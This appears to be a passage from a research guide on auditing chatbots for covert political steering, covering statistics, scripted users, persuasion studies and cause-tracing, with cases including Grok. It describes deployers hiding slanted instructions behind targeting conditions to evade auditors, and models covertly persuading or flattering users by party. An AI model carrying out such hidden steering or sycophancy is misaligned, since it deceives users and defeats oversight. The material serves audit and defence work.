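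Former government technology official David Nesting gave Lotz several harmless explanations. A question about the 2020 election may be so close to the model's threshold for refusing political questions that whether it answers is down to chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle the question differently. The site may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours, so some users could have been reading old ones. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, also thought chance could be responsible, but said that guardrails might be shaping answers to suit the president or his party.

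Chance could reasonably explain any single pair of answers. If the chatbot had refused the question half the time throughout, a reporter who asked once on each of two days would have had a one-in-four chance of seeing an answer followed by a refusal. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, because several people got refusals to several different questions in the same period. A new instruction would explain the pattern, but so would a change in how much traffic went to each model.

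The refusals began during the launch event, so an auditor running the test on this site would have needed a first batch of answers from before then. The site also stored answers, so ten repeats of a question within two hours might all return the same text and count as one answer. Spacing them out would take most of a day. The auditor could instead ask 20 differently worded questions once each and repeat the same 20 later. The permutation test then randomly swaps the two answers to each question, which allows 2²⁰, or about a million, arrangements. An auditor who checked only in the late afternoon of 30 September might still have found nothing unusual.

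A significant result would have confirmed that the answers had changed, but not that the change favoured Trump. A consistent refusal to discuss elections could be innocent, so the auditor would also have to ask about the other party, for example who won in 2016 or whether Bill Clinton was impeached. The Straits Times reports that on 30 September the chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, which is evidence against deliberate protection of Trump. But a hastily written filter that blocked only elections and scandals would produce the same result.

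Comparing the chatbot with its peers would not have required an early batch, but the choice of reference matters here too. A government chatbot that avoids politics might look unusual next to Gemini and Grok themselves just because it stays on topic. Chatbots from other public services would be a fairer comparison.

### The same model with a neutral prompt

The best reference for a suspected deployment is the same version of the same model, with the same documents, settings and system prompt, except for the suspected instruction. Any lean in the base model then affects both sides of the comparison. The auditor runs both at the same time, so an update can't cause a false alarm, and the auditor doesn't need a record of how the product behaved before the steering began.

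Amazon's copy of DeepSeek-R1 comes close to this, so it is more informative than the other reference models. It is still an imperfect match, because two companies can run different weights or settings under the same model name. The same is true of Meta's chatbot and Llama 4.

The deployer could run this comparison most accurately, since it has the prompt, the documents and any filters, but it is also the party under suspicion. The company that runs the model, either the upstream provider or a cloud host, could do it almost as well. It could take one request from the renters' assistant, delete the sentences about the rent cap, and ask both versions a hundred questions. It would need a copy of the prompt, which it may not have kept, and it would miss anything the deployer's software adds or removes afterwards.

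An outside auditor first has to know which model the product uses. Many products don't disclose it, and an announcement may not name the exact version. Gemini and Grok, for example, are families of models, so those names don't identify the versions behind America.gov. An auditor who knows the version can buy access, if the provider still sells it, and write a neutral prompt.

If the reference model has open weights, the auditor can run it privately and generate as many answers as they like. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a way to check whether an API is running the model it advertises. The test compares only one API answer to each question with many answers from the auditor's own copy. The questions resemble ordinary traffic so that a dishonest company can't recognise the test and send those requests to a different model. An auditor checking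 for political bias should disguise their questions for the same reason.

The outside auditor still has to guess what the deployer's prompt would have looked like without the political instruction. Trying several guesses is safer than relying on one, because harmless wording can affect the result, as Anthropic's consumer prompt did. In the earlier example, the assistant leaned 1.3 points toward Party A's rent cap. If five different neutral prompts gave leans between 0 and 0.4, the assistant's lean would be well above the neutral result whichever guess was most accurate. If they gave leans between 0 and 1.5, neutral wording alone could explain the assistant's lean, so the auditor couldn't attribute it to a political instruction.

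A deployer under pressure might offer to settle the matter by disclosing its system prompt. The auditor can then use Prompt Detective for its original purpose, running the disclosed prompt on the same model with the same documents and comparing the answers with those from the live product. A significant difference suggests that the deployer left something out of the prompt or changed the product in another way. Without a significant difference, the disclosed prompt may be genuine, or an omitted instruction may have been too subtle to detect with that many questions.

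## Slant that reaches only some users or appears rarely

Comparing a deployment with other models, or with its own past, works only if the auditor gets the same kind of answers as other users. A deployer can prevent that with a little extra code. The organisation behind the renters' assistant could add its hidden instruction to the system prompt only when one of these conditions holds:

- the visitor's internet address is in a city with a close council race;
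- the visitor mentions being a first-time voter;
- notes saved from earlier conversations suggest that the visitor is undecided;
- polling day is less than two weeks away;
- the question is about a rent increase, not repairs or deposits.

An auditor who didn't meet the condition would get balanced answers and accurately report them as balanced. The date condition is especially hard to audit because nobody can go back and ask again. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, points out that chatbot answers vary between people and change often, and that researchers have no way to see past answers. It wants researchers to look beyond one-off audits.

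### How many probes are enough

Suppose a deployment slants a share q of its answers, and an auditor sends it n independent probes. Each answer has a probability of 1 − q of being unslanted, so the probability that all n are unslanted is (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one slanted answer is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Share of answers slanted | Chance with 20 probes | Chance with 100 probes | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
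|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 2% | 33% | 87% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 39% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by q gives almost the same numbers as the last column. A rate of 2% is realistic for a cautious operator. In the universal basic income (UBI) experiment, each person with the steered chatbot had about 65 conversations, and the chatbot argued its assigned side in an average of 1.2 of them, or about 2%.

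If 149 probes find no slant, the auditor can be 95% confident that the deployment slants fewer than 2% of its answers, but cannot rule out rarer slant. For a renters' assistant with 8,000 conversations a week, a rate just under 2% would still mean about 150 slanted conversations each week.

The formula assumes each probe is drawn independently from all the questions users ask. Asking 15 questions ten times each produces 150 answers, but the repeats add little information if the slant depends on the question. If one question in 50 triggers it, 15 different questions have only a 26% chance of including at least one that does.

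The auditor also has to recognise slanted answers. If the judge misses half of them, a deployment that slants 2% of its answers will have only 1% correctly flagged, and the number of probes needed rises from 149 to 299. False flags cause more trouble. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary answers would flag one or two in 149 probes of an innocent deployment, so a single flag is only a reason to ask more about that subject. Distinguishing a deployment's 2% flag rate from a reference model's 1% takes about 2,300 answers from each of the two, and even then the test would miss the difference one time in five.

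An auditor who never meets the condition that triggers the slant can't detect it with any number of probes. If only visitors from one city get slanted answers, q is zero for an auditor who connects from anywhere else, so the formula gives a zero chance of detection for any n. Suppose that 4% of users live in that city and half of their answers are slanted, so that 2% of answers overall are slanted. An auditor who samples users at random needs 149 probes, but one who connects from the city needs five. Sending five probes from each of ten cities takes only 50 probes, but it works only if the targeted city is among the ten.

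The auditor has to think of the condition in advance, though, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten cities, five political identities and six topics make 300 combinations, so running five probes on each takes 1,500 in total.

### ChatGPT in people's own accounts

General models already answer differently depending on who is asking, even when no deployer has told them to. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) questioned 12 models almost daily during the campaign. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers found statements such as "I am a Democrat" swayed the models' answers to varying degrees.

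The Algorithms+Elections Project tested this with real users in the last four days before the November 2026 midterms. Its 160 participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Each installed a browser extension that sent the same kinds of election questions through their own ChatGPT account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Participants had separately told the researchers about their politics, and the researchers did not share this with ChatGPT.

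Asking twice in each setting shows the researchers how much answers vary when the setting stays the same. For example, if two answers with memory off differ by 0.5 points on the judges' scale, and an answer with memory on differs from one with memory off by 0.6, then memory accounts for the extra 0.1.

The actual effect was about that size. Turning memory on added 0.12 standard deviations to the usual difference between answers and moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party. These figures are preliminary, and the Algorithms+Elections Project is preparing a fuller report. An earlier write-up by the project also reported that answers with memory on were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

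An average shift of a tenth of a point could mean that everyone's answers moved by a tenth of a point, or that one person in ten saw a shift of a whole point and the rest saw none. An auditor looking for slant that reaches only some users needs to distinguish these two cases.

When slant depends on who the user is, the sample size is also the number of users, not the number of answers. An auditor who randomly chooses 160 users has a 96% chance of including someone from a group that makes up 2% of users, but a 55% chance if the group makes up 0.5%. A group that lives entirely outside the five states cannot be included.

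The project notes that models can often still see a user's full name, general location and usage data when memory is off. If ChatGPT had slanted its answers for everyone in Ohio, the slant would have appeared with memory on and off, so comparing the two would not have revealed it. The researchers could look for such a slant by comparing answers from different states to identically worded questions, such as how tariffs have affected the country.

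### Scripted users with assigned politics

An auditor can use scripted users instead of recruiting real people. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with models from six companies. The users differed only in a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed through their opinions over several messages of small talk. They then asked a question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. In another version of the script, the user asked the question without revealing a political identity.

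Two AI judges rated each answer about abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They counted an answer as a refusal if it set out both sides without favoring either.

| Model | Refusals when the user revealed nothing | Refusals in all conversations | Average positions, from the least to the most liberal by identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 92% | Mostly moderate |
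| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | None |

An auditor can ask many questions and still miss a difference in how a model answers different users. Claude never took a position on abortion in about 150 answers to users who revealed nothing about themselves. It took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users (48 of 139) and in 5% or fewer of its answers to any other group. The positions it took with strongly conservative users weren't all conservative, so it was not simply agreeing with them. An auditor who asked only as an anonymous user would have concluded that Claude stays out of the abortion debate.

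Averages can also hide a change over time. When Timoneda scored refusals as 5, the average on abortion fell only from 5.10 for Grok 3 to 4.72 for Grok 4.3. Among answers that took a position, however, the average for strongly liberal users fell from 9.2 to between 3.9 and 4.7. Grok 4.3 still shifted its answers toward the views of conservative users but no longer did so for liberal users.

The slant can also appear before the user asks the question, where an auditor who scores only the final answer would miss it. DeepSeek refused most direct questions about abortion, but its replies to the preceding small talk had already moved toward the user's view. Those replies scored an average of 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal users.

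With scripted users, an auditor can change one thing at a time. A real person's ChatGPT memory mixes party with other details such as age, job and hobbies, so the Princeton researchers could show that memory matters but not which part of it. However, scripted users have no real history. Timoneda also reached the closed models through their APIs and ran the open-weight ones locally, without the system prompts, memory and location data of the consumer apps, so the experiment is better evidence about models than about the products built on them.

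An auditor can make invented users somewhat more like real ones by giving them a history. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to convey three personas, two political and one neutral. For a suspected deployment, an auditor could sensibly run many inexpensive scripts first, then recruit real users from any group that seems to receive unusual answers.

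### Adapting to a user or serving a patron

A model that tells all users what they want to hear treats them differently without promoting one party's viewpoint. Auditors can distinguish this behavior from slant toward one party by testing how the model responds to users on both sides.

Suppose an auditor scripts two renters, one who likes the rent cap and one who prefers building subsidies, and scores the renters' assistant's answers to each from −3 (against the cap) to +3 (for it). If the answers score +1 and −1, the average is zero and the assistant is only following the user. If they score +1.2 and +0.8, the average is +1, so the assistant favours the cap whoever asks. Half the gap between the two scores measures how much the assistant adapts to the user, which is 1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

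Real models can lean one way overall and also adapt their position to the user. When GPT took a position on abortion, its average was 8.40 for the most favourable group of users and 4.82 for the least, so the midpoint was 6.6 and half the gap was 1.8. Grok's midpoint was 2.1 and half its gap was 2.0, although it took a position far less often. The two models therefore adapted by similar amounts around very different positions. A deployer that builds on either model inherits both the lean and the adaptation, so the auditor should run the same scripts on the reference model and subtract its results from those of the deployed model.

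This test works when the patron wants everyone to get the same message. But a patron could target only undecided voters, and scripts for the two committed sides would then not detect the slant.

The UBI experiment shows that totals can conceal the effect of a conditional instruction. The chatbot was told to oppose UBI with 903 people, nearly all of them supporters, and to support it with 519 people, most of them opponents. It raised the subject in an average of 3.0 conversations per person when told to support UBI and 1.8 when told to oppose it, or roughly 1,560 and 1,630 conversations in total. An auditor who pooled all the logs could have mistaken this for balance. Sorting the conversations by each user's own opinion would have shown that the chatbot was arguing against nearly everyone.

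### Whether rare slant changes minds

Slant so rare that auditors struggle to find it may also be too rare to matter. The UBI experiment is the best evidence on this so far. Velez and colleagues emailed invitations to almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 2,566 of the 3,160 participants completed the final survey. The sample was more Democratic and more politically engaged than the electorate.

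The hidden instruction had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. The researchers also treated support for a monthly payment of $1,500 as a vote in an imaginary referendum. By that measure, the hidden instruction moved about 1 voter in 100, though this estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. One openly persuasive conversation moved 21 in 100.

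Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between receiving a persuasive message and accepting it. The hidden instruction did poorly at both. With it, the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side rose by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people it reached, about a fifth of the 0.36 from an open conversation.

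People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their attitudes moved no further. The passages naming UBI had a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation, so each exposure may have been too weak for its effects to add up.

Direct persuasion works much better. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk about one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants' agreement moved by 9.4 percentage points in the average condition and by an estimated 15.9 in the most persuasive one. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o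 remained.

Opinions of well-known candidates seem harder to change. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her.

People in these studies had agreed to discuss politics, but users of a general chatbot seldom discuss it. In late September 2026, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and 0.01% asked whom to vote for, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues.

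In a product about one subject, such as the assistant for renters, nearly every conversation offers an opening for slant. The same researchers tested a situation closer to this in a pilot before the UBI experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly told it to argue that social media is good for mental health. Compared with a balanced instruction, this moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the UBI effect. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Hidden steering can evidently shift attitudes for at least a few weeks when the conversation is already on the relevant subject.

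### Whether effective steering has to be visible

Velez and colleagues argue that to persuade more people, a company's chatbot would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and either would make the steering easier to detect. Covert persuasion also has to appear in the chatbot's answers, where outside auditors can find it.

In the experiment, an auditor who knew what to look for could have caught the instruction, even though it changed almost nobody's mind. The steered chatbot mentioned UBI in 3.4% of conversations, so a random sample of 87 would have a 95% chance of including at least one mention. In conversations where the user gave the chatbot an opening, the rate was 11%, so 26 would be enough. The ordinary chatbot provides a clear comparison, since it argued the steered version's side only about 11 times across the 1,106 people in the control group.

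Effective persuasion is also likely to stand out to an auditor because it contains more factual claims and more errors. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive conversations contained an average of 22 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with about 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition.

The evidence that users would notice is weaker. People whose chatbot had the hidden instruction rated it as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to recommend it than the control group, but they trusted it as much and sent about as many messages. The researchers could detect the difference in ratings only by comparing about 2,000 people across two groups. An individual renter can't make that comparison and would have little reason to complain.

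Slant can also be hard to recognise when users see it, because it can lie in how accurate facts are framed. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had 336 people discuss US defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same accurate facts, but one framed them to favour cuts and another to favour increases, so fact-checking would not have revealed the slant. On average, people's spending preferences moved in the direction of the framing, although over half of the liberals who talked to the chatbot favouring increases resisted it. The study was small and exploratory and covered only one issue, and 178 of the 514 people recruited didn't complete it.

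The argument is weakest when steering depends on the user, because a deployer could press its case at length with 0.5% of users and leave everyone else alone. Those users might well notice, but an auditor drawing users at random would need 598 of them to have a 95% chance of including at least one targeted user. Targeting seems more useful for hiding than for persuading, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the individual made them only 0.43 percentage points more persuasive. It also limits the patron to a small audience, though that could be enough if those users are the voters who decide a close race.

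An auditor's chance of finding slant depends on the share of answers affected, but the number of votes the slant changes also depends on how many people use the product. Suppose five million people vote on a rent cap, and one million of them use a chatbot that secretly argues for it. A shift of one percentage point among those users would move 10,000 votes from no to yes and change the margin by 20,000 votes, or 0.4 points. That would be enough to overturn a defeat by 50.1% to 49.9%. If only 5,000 voters used the chatbot, the same shift would move 50 votes.

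Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election, but one percentage point may be too high an estimate for a real campaign. They chose UBI because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections. They also dropped a planned follow-up survey, so the study doesn't show whether the UBI effect would have lasted until a vote four weeks later. However, they didn't train the model to persuade. A determined company could, and its effect might be larger.

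## Tracing slanted answers to their cause

Suppose an auditor has found that the renters' assistant favours the rent cap far more than its reference model does, and has repeated the test often enough to rule out chance. The auditor still doesn't know the cause of the slant, which could be the hidden instruction, the document collection, a filter, the model's training or a website that the assistant found in a search. With more probes, the auditor could measure the slant more precisely but might not find its cause, because different configurations can produce the same answers.

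### Two systems with the same answers

Camargo proves this for two possible causes: a rule that changes the odds of each word, and a model with different weights. Suppose a model opens its answers about rent caps with the safeguard framing 40% of the time and the burden framing 60% of the time, and the deployer wants 80% and 20%. Because the steering rule multiplies each option's probability by e^(λ × steering score), the deployer can get exactly the probabilities it wants by choosing this score:

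steering score = (1/λ) × ln(target probability ÷ original probability)

Multiplying the score by λ cancels the 1/λ, and raising e to the result cancels the logarithm (ln). The rule therefore multiplies the original probability by target ÷ original, which gives the target.

| Opening | Original model | Target ÷ original | Steering score when λ = 1 | What users receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | 40% | 2 | 0.69 | 80% |
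| Burden | 60% | 1/3 | −1.10 | 20% |

Suppose another company trains a model that opens with the safeguard framing 80% of the time and adds no steering rule. A million probes would produce about 800,000 safeguard openings from either system. The auditor could measure that rate very precisely and still not know which system they were testing.

The proof assumes that the original model gives every answer in the target at least some chance, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. This usually holds, since models give almost every token at least a tiny probability. More importantly, the proof assumes that the steering rule can be as complex as necessary. To match the other model on every question, the rule would need the right score for every token after every possible text, and a deployer who could calculate all those scores would practically have the other model already. Real rules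 would be cruder. For example, a rule that favoured the word "protect" whenever rent came up might put it in some odd places, and an auditor could notice. So the proof rules out an output test that works against every possible rule, but output tests may still detect some of the rules deployers actually use.

Camargo extends the argument to hidden prompts, retrieval and changes to activations, but the proof covers only the token rule. A paragraph of instructions can't reproduce every possible set of probabilities, but if its effects are close enough to those of another cause, an auditor with a few hundred answers can't tell the two causes apart.

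### Changing one part at a time

Someone who can run the parts of a deployment separately can find the cause of slanted answers by experiment. In an invented example, an investigator has the assistant's model, instructions and documents. The investigator measures how much the assistant's answers lean toward Party A with and without the instruction about the rent cap, and again after replacing the organisation's documents with a balanced collection.

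| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced documents | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| The organisation's documents | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The instruction adds 0.7 points with balanced documents and 0.9 with the organisation's own. Replacing the balanced documents with the organisation's own adds 0.2 without the instruction and 0.4 with it. Each change made alone adds 0.7 and 0.2 respectively, which together account for 0.9 of the 1.1-point difference between the top left and bottom right cells. The other 0.2 appears only when both are present, perhaps because the model follows the instruction to praise the cap by using arguments from Party A's briefings. There is no single correct way to divide that 0.2 between the two causes, but the instruction is the larger one however it is divided.

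An outsider usually can't run this experiment without legal powers, technical proof of the configuration or the deployer's cooperation. But Camargo notes that some deployments also expose token probabilities, open weights or inspectable code. If the deployment's probabilities match those of a trusted copy of the model on the same full text, neither a steering rule nor altered weights can explain the slant on those questions. Request logs would also help, as would a leaked instruction that the auditor could run on the same model.

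Without any of these, the auditor has to work out what each possible cause would do and look for the differences.

### Opinions from the training data

A base model can pick up a government's views from its training data without anyone at the deployer or the upstream provider intending it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open collection of training data, for text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found close matches in 1.64% of its Chinese-language documents, or about 3.1 million, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect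 most of the text.

To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers further trained the open-weight model Llama 2 13B on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on similar events and a random sample of Chinese web text had weaker effects.

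Outsiders can't retrain commercial models or see their training data, so Waight and colleagues compared answers across languages. They put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language, and asked nine research assistants which was more favourable to China's government. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% when the questions were not about China. In a wider test of 37 countries, models tended to give more favourable answers about governments in the local language than in English in countries where the press was less free. The researchers say that none of these results is decisive on its own, and that they can't know how closely their training experiment resembles what commercial developers do.

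If a renters' assistant favours rent caps, an auditor can test whether the slant comes from training data by putting the same questions to the bare model in several languages. If the bare model also favours rent caps, most strongly in the language of a country whose state media promote them, training data is a likely cause, although the deployer may have chosen the model for its slant. If the bare model is balanced in every language but the assistant is slanted in all of them, the cause is more likely to be something in the deployment.

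### Websites built for chatbots

If an assistant searches the web, a third party can influence its answers by publishing pages for it to find. Ben Torres Ezrick, a former executive at the video platform Rumble, built a site called the Ballot Brief, where AI agents compile profiles of political candidates. He intended the profiles for chatbots as well as people.

In *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, Duncan and Schaul (2026) tested for The Washington Post how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief. They asked chatbots from six companies for a voter guide covering an address in each of about 3,100 US counties. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Ezrick's own data showed more than 680,000 references from Microsoft's AI systems in 30 days.

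The Post found errors on the site but did not find a political slant. In *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, Werdmuller (2026) worries about a slant because Ezrick was chief marketing officer at Rumble, which Werdmuller calls far-right. A founder's previous job is a good reason to check the profiles for bias, but it isn't evidence that they are biased or that anyone paid for them to be.

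The errors can help trace an answer to its source. The Ballot Brief credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the mistake to the Post. The Post's companion story, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), describes a small site that listed a Georgia county in the wrong congressional district. ChatGPT cited the site and repeated the error. A copied mistake is stronger evidence than a citation alone, since a chatbot can cite a page without taking much from it. If the renters' assistant repeated an unusual error about what building subsidies cost, an auditor could search for the page it came from.

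An auditor can also ask unrelated products that search the web the same questions. A site that has spread widely should appear in several of them, as the Ballot Brief did in ChatGPT and Copilot. If only the renters' assistant relies on a site that favours Party A, the deployer's source settings are a more likely explanation. Truth Social's search tool cited different sources from Perplexity's public site, which pointed to source settings chosen by the deployer.

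Testers have to collect the answers they are comparing at about the same time, because chatbots' sources change quickly. ChatGPT's use of the Ballot Brief fell to 4% in a second round of tests, after the Post shared its results with OpenAI. Claude relied on established non-profit guides in the first round but often cited the Ballot Brief in the second, and Anthropic did not explain the change.

A missing source can be misleading too. Other researchers found that Ballotpedia, a long-established election reference site, had been blocking ChatGPT. Ballotpedia's chief executive told the Post that faulty security settings were responsible. An auditor who noticed only that ChatGPT never cited Ballotpedia could have wrongly accused OpenAI of excluding it.

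### Updates and filters

Routine changes to a product can produce a sudden political slant. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on X, where it answers users who tag it. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update to the bot's software and said it had removed the outdated code responsible.

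An update to a general model should also change unrelated products that use it. An update to the organisation's own software would affect only its assistant, so an outside observer could not distinguish it from a new political instruction. The best evidence would be the organisation's code history, which would show whether the slant began with an edit about rent caps or with an unrelated bug fix.

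A safety filter may be the cause when the slant consists of refusals. The auditor can put the refused questions to the same model through the provider's API, without the deployer's instructions. If it refuses them in much the same words, the provider's safeguards are probably responsible. If it answers them, the deployment probably added the refusal, though not necessarily for political reasons. For example, a list of banned words meant to stop abuse might include a nickname for Party B's supporters. The auditor can check for this by rewording the questions without the nickname. A word filter would let them through, but an instruction to avoid Party B's policies probably wouldn't. Outsiders never settled whether the refusals on America.gov came from an instruction, a filter or chance.

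### Grok and South Africa

The best-known attempt to trace a political slant ended with a company's statement about its own product. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X users who had asked about something else, and it stopped within hours. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* reported that when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers.

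Before xAI gave an explanation, outside experts tried to infer the cause from Grok's answers. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that someone had probably added text to the system prompt. He argued that a subtler change to the model's weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken longer to make. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the prompt, but said that fine-tuning could have had the same effect if it had taught the model to overuse a new pattern. He also compared Grok's behaviour to a demonstration in which Anthropic altered Claude's internal workings so that it kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Changes to the prompt, the weights or the activations could therefore all have produced the same behaviour.

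Grok's own explanations didn't help identify the cause. Its reply to CNBC was that nobody had programmed it to promote the claim, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Its later reply to the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci was that someone had changed its instructions, and it included the purported text. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warns against relying on that text because chatbots fabricate information, including about themselves.

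On the night of 15 May, xAI announced that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time the previous day. According to the statement, most of which IT-Online reproduced, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", violated xAI's policies and circumvented the company's review process. The table compares the main claims with the evidence outsiders had.

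| Claim | Evidence from outside xAI |
|---|---|
| Grok raised South Africa in unrelated answers | Public posts, and CNBC's reproduction of the behaviour |
| A change to the system prompt caused it | Experts' inferences from the answers |
| Someone made the change at 3:15 a.m. | Unusual posts that day, but no record of the edit |
| Nobody had authorised the change | None |
| The change circumvented xAI's review process | None |

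Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show and asked whether it was true, according to an Associated Press report carried by the American television station WAVY. Grok replied about white genocide. Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response, because chatbots' answers usually vary a lot and Grok's repeated nearly identical points. Her independent observation supports xAI's explanation that someone had directed the answers, but it doesn't show who did so or whether they had permission.

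Some parts of xAI's statement are more credible than others. Admitting that someone could change a political instruction without review was embarrassing, so xAI had little reason to invent it. But calling the change unauthorised protected the company's leadership from blame. VentureBeat noted that xAI named no one and gave no technical detail about what had changed. Gizmodo pointed out that the statement strongly suggested an insider was responsible but didn't plainly say it was an employee. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* later stated as fact that a staff member had made the change alone, which goes further than xAI's statement.

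Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll around that time, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible.

xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts, which let outsiders test a cause for themselves. For the analysis that The Decoder describes, New York Times reporters used Grok's API to ask 41 political questions under prompts that xAI had used at different times. Under the version from 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the July version, which told it to be "politically incorrect", it said that data associated the left with more violent incidents. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, according to the Times passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. A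 version for businesses, without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

If the reporters kept the model and settings the same, the prompts must have caused the differences they measured. But applying that result to the Grok that people used on X requires trusting that xAI published the prompts it was actually running. Willison found that xAI's explanation of the antisemitic posts in July quoted an instruction that did not appear in the history of its published prompts, so nobody working only from that history could have tested it.

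### Identifying the model behind a product

The Times reporters knew which company's model they were testing. The renters' assistant may not disclose its model, and an investigator who compares it with the wrong one could measure a large slant that the deployer didn't add. In Convovo's election test, GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97% of its major-party picks and Grok 4.7 chose them in 8%. If a voter guide passed on GPT's picks unchanged and was compared with Grok, it would show an excess lean of (97 − 3) − (8 − 92) = 178 points toward the Democrats.

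Researchers try to identify a hidden model by its *fingerprint*, the characteristic pattern in its answers. The method in *LLMmap* (2024) has three main steps:

1. The tester sends a product a few questions that models tend to answer differently.
2. Software converts the questions and answers into a list of numbers.
3. A trained classifier compares the list with those of known models and picks the best match.

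*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reproduced LLMmap with eight questions, on a task that is probably harder than recognising a known version. LLMmap had to rank the candidate parents of 22 suspect models. It put the correct parent first for 5 of them (23%) and in the top three for 11. An auditor who accepted its first choice would usually have used the wrong parent. It would be safer to compare the suspect model with several plausible parents and check whether the slant appears in every comparison.

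System prompts make it harder to identify the underlying model because they change the answers that the identification software analyzes. If the renters' assistant is told to reply in two short sentences and discuss only housing, its answers will hide many of the model's habits, and it may refuse the software's special questions. *Invisible Traces* (2025) tested identification on 1,000 simulated products with varied system prompts, including some that used retrieval or told the model to reason step by step. The most accurate method combined LLMmap with a classifier that analyzes answers to ordinary questions, and it became more accurate with more answers. An auditor could collect ordinary answers about rent without making the assistant refuse or alerting the deployer.

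*SetPrint* (Han, Kang et al., 2026) instead makes small changes to each question and compares how two models' answers change. It subtracts each model's average change, then checks whether the same edit affects both models' answers similarly. On LeaFBench, a set of tests for tracing one model to another, SetPrint outperformed earlier methods that need no training. Comparing changes may cancel out some habits that a system prompt adds to every answer, such as a formal tone, but an instruction that applies only to some questions would still interfere with the comparison.

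If the auditor already suspects a particular model, they can compare it with the API directly. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a batch of answers from a trusted copy of the model with a batch from the API, using the same questions and settings. Software measures how closely the answers match, character by character or token by token. If both batches come from the same model, answers from different batches should be about as similar as answers from the same batch. The rank-based uniformity test, described in *DiFR* (2025), instead uses the auditor's own copy to rank a single API answer among the possible answers to each question. If the models are the same, every rank should come up about equally often over many questions.

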